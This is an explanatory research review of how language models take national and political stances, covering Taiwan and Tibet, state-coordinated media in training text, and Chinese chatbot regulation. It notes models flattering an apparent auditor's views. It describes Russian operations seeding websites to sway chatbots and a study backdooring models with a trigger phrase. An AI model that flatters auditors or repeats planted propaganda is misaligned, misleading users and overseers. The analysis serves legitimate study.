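The effects of language and origin also vary widely by topic. Averaging the paper's issue-level figures gives 0.11 for language and 0.08 for origin on China-related issues, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 on US-related issues. Origin has by far its largest effects on two issues, the treatment of the Uyghurs (0.467) and China's control over Tibet (0.414). Without them, the average effect of origin on China-related issues would fall to about 0.06, the same as on US-related issues.

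American and Chinese models differ on those two issues even when the questions are in English. The paper also reports Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link between model origin and stance) to 1 (a complete link). For the Uyghurs it is 0.60 in English and 0.94 in Chinese, and for Tibet it is 0.65 and 0.91. The study tested only two models from each country, so these figures may not hold for Chinese and American models generally.

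An earlier and smaller study, *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025), also found more overlap than expected. It put 50 geopolitical questions to the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites in English. ChatGPT had predicted that the American and Chinese governments would strongly disagree on 30 of them, but the two chatbots' answers were often compatible, including on whether Hong Kong is independent. DeepSeek's website declined to answer six questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China.

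### American values and Beijing's position on Taiwan

A model can give answers similar to Americans' on values surveys and still support Beijing's position on Taiwan, partly because the surveys contain no questions about Taiwan. The similarity score that Haslett and colleagues used covers dozens of items on care, loyalty, sex and punishment. A model could repeat the Chinese government's position on every territorial dispute without changing that score.

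General values also do not settle particular disputes. Two people who both believe that nations should govern themselves can disagree about whether Taiwan is a nation, and someone who values loyalty could side with either government. A developer who wanted to please Beijing would therefore need to change a model's answers on only a few subjects, and could leave its answers on others, such as divorce, unchanged.

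DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen 3 model resembled Americans in the values surveys, but when Lim and Röttger asked them in Chinese to write about American policy on Taiwan, they took stances more favourable to China than the American models did.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in both Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty without being evasive or using Beijing's stock phrases. Qwen2.5-72B, the model that looked American in one values study and Chinese in another, passed three questions in Chinese and two in English, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and did most of the scoring. The pass criteria reflect one side of the dispute, so an answer that set out both governments'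 claims without endorsing either could fail.

DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support that. Even if four answers changed between the languages, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The much larger study by Lim and Röttger found instead that DeepSeek was more favourable to China in Chinese.

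Values and stance are partly connected, however. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested both in eight models from the United States, China and France. It measured values with the F-scale, a set of 30 statements from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes, and stance with 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. In English, most models rejected authoritarian statements and rated authoritarian leaders poorly. In Mandarin, both their ratings of authoritarian leaders and their agreement with some of the statements rose significantly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people need strict discipline rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a six-point scale.

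All these results are for specific model versions, and developers have since replaced many of them. The table groups the models by the year each first came out.

| Study | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 or early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | GPT-4, Baichuan2-13B, Yi-34B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Ernie 4.5, Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B |
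| Negru and colleagues | – | Llama 3, Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Buyl and colleagues | Baichuan 2 | The other 18 models | – |
| Lim and Röttger | – | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-3 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | – | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Ministral-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B |
| Ko | – | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Max, DeepSeek R1, MiniMax M2, Kimi K2.5 |

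The leader ratings in *Do language models favor their home countries?* date from May 2025 or earlier, and the ChatGPT and DeepSeek answers in *Echoes of Power* date from early 2025. None of these studies, apart from Ko's small test, covers a model released after July 2025.

### The dispute over how to measure political leanings

Some researchers doubt that questionnaires can reveal a model's leanings. Few users ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and Buyl and colleagues argue that answers to such questions may poorly reflect what models write in normal use. Answers can also change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds that models may tend to agree with any statement they are given, so it also uses open-ended answers. People answer surveys differently depending on the interviewer, and *Political Bias Audits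 of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's score may likewise depend on who it infers is asking.

Answers can also vary from one run to the next. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, concludes that giving a model a political questionnaire once is an unreliable way to find its position. Its remedy is to average over many runs and variations. Haslett and colleagues ran each condition 20 times, which addresses random variation between runs but not the effect of wording, because they used the same survey text each time.

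A big advantage of questionnaires is that people have answered them too. Researchers can say that a model resembles Americans more than Chinese people only because thousands of Americans and Chinese people answered the same questions. They have no comparable collection of human responses to writing tasks, such as drafting a letter to a boss about Tibet.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two ways of measuring the political stance of the same models. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 66 models answered a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The models agreed most with left-wing parties, and their country of origin did not predict their position. Leading models from nine developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, also voted on 48 real Swiss referenda after reading the official summaries.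 Most of these models' votes best matched centre or centre-right parties, and a model's questionnaire score did not predict how it voted.

When a model is forced to choose, a habit of voting no can also look like an ideology. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the referenda and Mistral on 83 percent, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A test made up mostly of conservative proposals would have put both on the left. Barmettler's results cover Swiss domestic politics, so they do not show how the same models treat foreign states, but they are a good reason not to infer a model's stance on Taiwan from its place on a left–right scale.

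Open-ended writing is also hard to use for comparing models, because another model usually has to grade the texts and the wording of the request has a large effect. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 passages on 14 topics from 11 models in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote arguments for a position, arguments against it and neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The wording of individual requests accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Of the remaining 12 percent, language accounted for about five times as much as the choice of model.

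Model origin may still matter. The researchers measured each model's neutral passages against its own arguments. If a model wrote a weak case against its government and a strong case for it, a text halfway between them would count as neutral even though it favoured the government. Chinese and American developers also have less reason to differ on the topics tested, such as gender, immigration and climate change, than on Tibet.

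The effect of language is also disputed. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 (both 2024), GPT-5.2 (2025) and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, using the Political Compass, a popular 62-statement test. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, the one that was further left or more libertarian in English was not in Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were nearly tied. The broad pattern held with new translations, but changing the wording or the test altered the size of some shifts and reversed a few. The paper cites a study by Weeber and colleagues (2026) that found hardly any differences between five Western European languages.

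*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that five of seven chat models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, a split that could easily be chance. Qwen was one of the two exceptions. It was already so favourable in English that it had little room to rise, and it became somewhat less favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek and the Qwen model in Lim and Röttger's study became more favourable in Chinese, so whether Chinese models are more pro-China in Chinese may depend on the questions asked.

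*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whom models help, rather than what they write about countries, and found no effect of model origin. The researchers sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else. They swapped the nationalities of the user and the person who would lose out, and counted refusals. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help weaken someone from the United States or one of its allies than someone from China or one of its allies, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. The researchers had expected each model's bias to follow its developer's country.

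That is evidence that Chinese models don't favour China in everything they do. But the requests were in English and described invented situations, such as a dispute with a logistics supervisor. Even a strong stance on Tibet or the Uyghurs would rarely have affected a model's answers.

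## Where a model's national leaning comes from

A model could learn to favour a state from its training text or from its post-training. A model that learned Chinese largely from what censors allow online may repeat the government's positions even if nobody at the company wants it to. In post-training, a developer may reward answers that favour its home government, on purpose or by accident. An effect of training text would make a model's stance change with the prompt language, even on matters its developer has no interest in, while an effect of post-training would make models from different developers differ even in the same language. Both patterns occur. There is extensive evidence that text matters, but the best direct evidence for post-training comes from one study of seven small models.

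### State-coordinated media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that a model's national leaning comes from its training text. Its six linked studies begin with state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. The researchers had two Chinese collections of this text, one of 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers had printed from central government scripts, and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

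The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set of cleaned web pages that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted two documents as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate, but among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword.

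Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the official wording had spread to other websites, so a developer could not remove it just by blocking official domains.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's own summary in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio compares copies of the state-produced news on any site with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

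OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested for state media indirectly. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the output came close to the other ten. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. Although official prose is repetitive, the researchers estimated that these phrases were harder to guess than the comparison phrases, so the models had probably seen them in training.

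A model can repeat a phrase without favoring a side, so the third study used an experiment to test whether training data can make a model favor one. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three versions and the original model the same English-language post-training.

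GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers. If the extra training text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

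That percentage measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. One example suggests the changes could be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, and so did a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages that share written characters with it, above all Japanese. It also appeared in English answers.

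The experiment may well exaggerate what happens in a commercial model. The articles were the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. Llama 2's training data also had hardly any other Chinese text to dilute them, whereas a commercial model is trained on the same articles among millions of other Chinese pages. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present their results as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

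### The same model in two languages

If commercial models did absorb this text, they should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine raters could not tell the original language. The raters judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

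To test more models, the researchers then used a language model as the judge. The larger models showed bigger gaps. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable 84.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but none showed a clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The outlook of China's press would explain this difference between countries better than a general politeness in Chinese, which would apply to all of them.

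The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, and the gap remained. The researchers also looked at the political requests that Chinese-language users made to ChatGPT in the WildChat collection. In half of them, users wanted something written, such as a school essay or a work document, and in 30 percent they wanted opinions or information. A slant may therefore spread through essays and reports as well as answers to direct questions.

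The last study extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. The researchers asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models 134 questions about each country, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to its government than the English one. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

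This difference between languages is probably the best evidence that training text affects a model's leaning, because it is hard to explain by the developer's intentions. An American company has no obvious reason to make its model describe the government of Turkmenistan more favorably in Turkmen than in English.

It is still only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom often have languages with little text online, and a model that writes a language poorly might fall back on bland praise. But then it should praise other governments too, and the researchers found that the pattern did not extend to questions about the United States and China. The pattern also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. Sincere opinion is harder to rule out, because some people in these countries presumably write warmly about their governments because they approve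 of them, and a model would learn from that text as well.

Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies settles the matter alone, but they argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. The main limits they name are that their collections cover only part of what the Chinese state does to the media, and that nobody outside the companies can test the explanation by training a commercial model without the suspect text.

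Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared the companies had essentially retired the models in it, so the team reran the analyses on newer ones. The results, on the *Cross-National Audit* page of the project's website, cover models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Local-language answers were again more favourable where the press is less free.

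The rerun changed the method by dropping any question that a model refused in either language. This removed 2.5 percent of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only the two-thirds of questions that it answered in both languages, and those are unlikely to be the most sensitive ones.

### Text published for chatbots to find

China's scripted articles were meant for Chinese readers, so their influence on American chatbots looks like a side effect. The team writes in Good Authority that it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though it expects them to try. Others think Russia has already started trying to do this.

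The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It is separate from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* and from Pravda.ru. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

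The Pravda network publishes so much for so few readers that its owners may intend it for machines. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was describing his own method, so his remark does not prove what the network's owners intend.

A different Russian operation provides better evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a company under American, British and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation. The documents describe plans for websites that would sway search engines and chatbots, including a project for Germany with about 200,000 web pages and an imitation of Wikipedia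 for Armenia with false claims about Armenian politicians. The agency's operators built at least three imitations of Wikipedia before the hosting company blocked them.

A planted web page can influence a chatbot's answers through pretraining or live search. The operator can keep the page out of live search by blocking the site, but a leaning learned in training stays in the model's parameters and in every downloaded copy.

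The evidence for the training route is thin so far. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers take their text. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be about 0.002 percent of one release. The share would be much higher among pages on a narrow topic, such as an alleged weapons laboratory in Ukraine.

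DFRLab also tested whether a model had absorbed Russian text. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. But the model's training text ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its pages, so the test is not evidence about Pravda.

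A page saved in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or no single page may have appeared often enough for the model to memorise it. Common Crawl saved only empty pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge's pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

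DFRLab warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model, citing a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In that study, researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Nothing else in the training text showed a different response to that phrase, whereas many accurate pages contradict a false story about the war in Ukraine. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how much text it would take to change a model's stance.

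Planted claims can also reach a model through sites that developers trust. An earlier investigation, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to correct misleading posts. A developer that blocks Pravda's own domains would still collect any claims that those articles repeat.

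### Live search and gaps in reliable coverage

Most of the alarming figures about Russian propaganda in chatbots come from tests in which the chatbots could search the web, and the results vary widely. NewsGuard's audit is the best known. Later tests appeared in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) and in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In 2026 the British think tank Demos published another, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned one, reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

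| Audit | Answers | Questions | Repeated or supported the claims | Cited Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 15 false claims that Pravda had spread, each put in three ways | 34% | 12% linked to Pravda |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 13 yes-or-no questions, 10 of them about narrow claims | 5% | 8% linked to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | Not measured | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
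| Demos, July 2026 (from InternetUA) | 3,000 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% | Not given |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% | Not given |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to produce misinformation, and another third were worded as if the false claim were true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, 11 percent of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, but 24 percent did when the user demanded material for a pro-Russian view. GDI asked only about subjects that the mainstream press had barely covered, so high figures are to be expected.

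NewsGuard's figures also do not show that Pravda caused the errors. The chatbots it tested repeated a false claim in about 151 of the 450 answers, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the claim. So at least 95 of the false answers did not link to Pravda. The chatbots may have drawn on Pravda without linking to it, found the claim elsewhere, or agreed with a leading question. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to Pravda in his entire audit.

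Alyukov and colleagues think the real problem is "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. When they asked four chatbots three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. All 34 answers that linked to it came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. About ten others were still unhelpful because they treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

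This is good evidence that Pravda had not changed how those chatbots discussed the war in general. It is weaker evidence against seeding, because seeding and data voids can both be at work. No reliable outlet has yet covered a newly invented story, so whoever invents it creates both the gap and the text that fills it. Anyone planting stories for chatbots would expect to succeed first on obscure questions. The researchers respond that Pravda republishes everything, famous or obscure, and does not seem to aim at gaps. That may be its strategy, but a user who asks about the Armenian laboratories gets the same answer whether or not Pravda was aiming at a gap.

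The most recent evidence comes from an automated audit that Greene and Shapiro published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and discuss in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. The chatbots did so less on general questions about Ukraine than on stories the Kremlin was pushing, and when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher earlier figures mainly to smaller samples of questions and models.

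A typical question about the war seldom brings up Russian propaganda, but a question about an obscure rumour may often do so. An investigation by Reporters Without Borders also found that most chatbots give users access to material from Russian state media that the EU has sanctioned, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

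An audit with search switched on tests the model and the search engine together, so none of these figures describes a leaning in the model's parameters alone. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how chatbots answer questions about Iran in Persian, separates the two. In one part, five models each use their own company's search. In the other, those five and two more all use the same outside search engine. Differences that disappear in the second part came from the search, and the rest must come mostly from the models.

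### What post-training adds

In *It's the humans, not the data*, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent compared base models with the chat models made from them to isolate the effect of post-training. They tested seven pairs of open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters per model. Three pairs came from Western developers (Meta, Google and the French company Mistral) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

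The researchers gave each model short descriptions of invented incidents between two real countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. The researchers measured the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word, without generating a written reply. This method works with base models as well as chat models.

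The researchers repeated each question with the countries in the opposite order, to cancel any tendency to pick the first option. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, since a model that really preferred one country should then reverse its choice. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually did this.

They reported the results as log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

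A score of 0 means no preference, a positive score favours China, and raising *e* to the score gives the odds. Qwen 2.5, from Alibaba, scored −0.15 as a base model. Since *e* to the power −0.15 is about 0.86, the odds of siding with China were 0.86 to 1, which is close to even. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21. The results for all four Chinese pairs, with the questions in English, were:

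| Model | Base log-odds | Chat log-odds | Base odds for China | Chat odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China. All three Western models moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. The shift therefore matched the developer's side in six of the seven pairs.

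An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened Qwen's preference but did not remove it, cutting the odds on the "more justifiably" question from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Among invented countries, Qwen rated "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, highest and "Bretherland", which sounds English, lowest, so its preference did not come only from facts about China's conduct.

However, six out of seven is weak evidence of a general rule. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, 12.5% of the time, which is the paper's p-value of 0.125. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032.

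Two of the pairs are also doubtful. Zhipu's base model behaved so differently from the other six that the researchers suspect it had already received some post-training. Without that pair, the count is five out of six and the p-value rises to 0.22. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its starting score means very little. Mistral's chat model also sided against France in English and favoured it only in French. "Matching the developer's side" here means being for or against China, not favouring the developer's own country.

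Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the size of its preference depended on the format. When the researchers had it write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, its odds fell to about 2.3 to 1, and it actually picked China barely more often than the other country. The models are also small compared with those behind popular chatbots, and larger ones may behave differently.

Another difficulty is that a base model may have a leaning that its answers don't show. Since it hasn't been trained to answer questions, it may divide its probability about evenly between "A" and "B" whatever associations it has with the two countries. Post-training might then simply expose a leaning that the training text had already created. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this possibility but think Qwen is evidence against it, because its base model put nearly all its probability on "A" and "B" and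 still showed no preference. That shows that the base model understood the format, but not that its answers reflected everything it had learned about the two countries.

Results from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, provide some support for the idea that the developer affects a model's national leaning. Waight and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99 percent of their questions, in both English and Chinese. Because the gap appears in both languages, the language of the question cannot explain it. But DeepSeek and OpenAI also chose different pretraining text, so the comparison does not show whether post-training caused the gap.

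In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report nearly the opposite of what Bladon and Bent found. They compared the political stances in open models' training data with the stances the models took. The two were already strongly correlated in most base models and remained so after post-training. However, the study covered left-right politics, not rivalry between states. A developer may leave a model's views on taxation much as the training text made them and still change its answers about China, deliberately or not.

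Even if post-training creates the leaning, it may be accidental. Raters may prefer answers that match what they read in their own newspapers, and training a model to be cautious may teach it to avoid criticising some governments more than others. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether the leaning is accidental or a deliberate policy, or which stage of post-training is responsible.

### How both explanations can be true

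The two sets of evidence mostly concern different comparisons. Waight and colleagues compared one model's answers in two languages, and the differences they found more likely come from its training text. Bladon and Bent's main result compares two versions of a model in English, a language in which their base models showed little favour towards China. A Chinese chat model could get a general tilt from its developer and a further tilt from the language the user writes in.

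Bladon and Bent's own figures give some evidence of the second tilt. All seven of their *base* models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, chance would produce seven shifts in the same direction only one time in 64. These models had not been through post-training, apart perhaps from Zhipu's, so the most likely cause is the text they were trained on. However, the shifts were small. Qwen's base model moved only from −0.15 to about −0.02, which is still neutral. The researchers also had the scenarios translated in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have prompted answers closer to Xinhua's.

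Bladon and Bent's choice of topics probably hides some of the effect of training text. They used invented incidents and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen. State-coordinated wording is most common in pages about Chinese leaders and institutions, the topics Waight and colleagues asked about. A model might have learned the official view of the Communist Party from its training text and still show no leaning on who was to blame for an invented airspace violation.

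Post-training may also be less thorough in some languages than in others. If a developer does most of it in English, the leanings a model picked up from Turkmen or Tajik text could largely survive. That would explain how the same American models can criticize a government in English but describe it favorably in the local language. In the Llama experiment, the effect of scripted news survived English-language post-training, though that training was much lighter than a commercial model's.

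Separating the two causes would take an experiment that varies both. Researchers would pretrain two base models on the same text, except that for one they would replace the state-coordinated media and all its copies with other Chinese pages on the same subjects. They would then post-train each base model twice, once with a Chinese developer's raters and instructions and once with an American developer's. Finally, they would test the resulting four chat models and the two base models in both Chinese and English. The test would have to suit both base and chat models, perhaps by having them continue the opening of a news report.

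If switching the post-training changed the English log-odds by 3, while removing state media from the pretraining text changed them by 0.3, post-training would be the main cause of the leaning in English. The balance might be different in Chinese, and the effect of state media might depend on which post-training followed. If the two base models already differed in Chinese before post-training, that would confirm that pretraining text alone can create a leaning.

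Pretraining even two large models for this purpose would be very expensive. Bladon and Bent suggest the cheaper step of testing intermediate versions of OLMo, an American model whose developers publish those versions and its training data. That could show when a leaning appears and whether it follows a particular batch of text or round of post-training. It would not explain Qwen's leaning, because Alibaba does not disclose enough about its post-training for outsiders to do the same.

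## How the Chinese state controls what chatbots say

China's rules are the clearest example of a state controlling chatbots by law. Outsiders can read the rules that Alibaba has to follow, although they cannot see how it trained Qwen to answer political questions. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to tell the internet regulator how it vetted the training data, how it tested the model and which words make the chatbot cut an answer short. The rules cover what people in China can read, but they also affect users in other countries. It is much harder to establish whether anyone in Beijing intends that effect.

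### The rules and the filing process

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", twelve official virtues that include patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. Even a true statement can break the rule against harming the nation's image, for example by describing a massacre that the government ordered.

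Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release. The CAC is the internet regulator and answers directly to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company that served only foreigners would apparently not have to file. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) therefore overstates the Measures' scope when it describes them as requiring approval for every Chinese model. But the best-known developers all run public chatbots in mainland China, so they must complete both steps.

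From the accounts of Pan and Xu and of Colville and colleagues, it goes roughly like this:

1. The company collects training data that it can defend as lawful, and writes down how its staff labelled and vetted the data.
2. It tests the model with questions meant to provoke forbidden answers, a practice called red-teaming, and keeps the list of questions.
3. It draws up at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that will make the model give an incomplete answer.
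4. It submits all this to the CAC, whose staff reportedly question the model themselves.
5. After the launch, it has to screen for illegal content and retrain the model if necessary.

The state thus influences the training data, the post-training and the filters, but the company does the censoring. The CAC does not publish its exact criteria for approving a model, so a company that is unsure what is allowed has good reason to be very cautious, and some refusals may go further than any official would have asked. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing, according to CAC figures that Pan and Xu cite.

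The companies keep their test questions secret, but in May 2025 the standards committee under the CAC released a document with 31 criteria for a model's output. Colville and colleagues reproduce sample questions that the committee appears to have written. One, listed as a risk to national unity, is how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, listed under terrorism and extremism, is how to make art that touches "the moral edge". The only question about biological weapons is how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

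The list also covers foreign opinion. One sample question asks how to spread "anti-China propaganda" that would change how people overseas see China's policies, and another asks whether foreign media often report on China inaccurately. The committee evidently regards China's reputation abroad as a security matter. But the test is for chatbots that serve the Chinese public, and a chatbot could presumably pass many of these questions by declining to answer.

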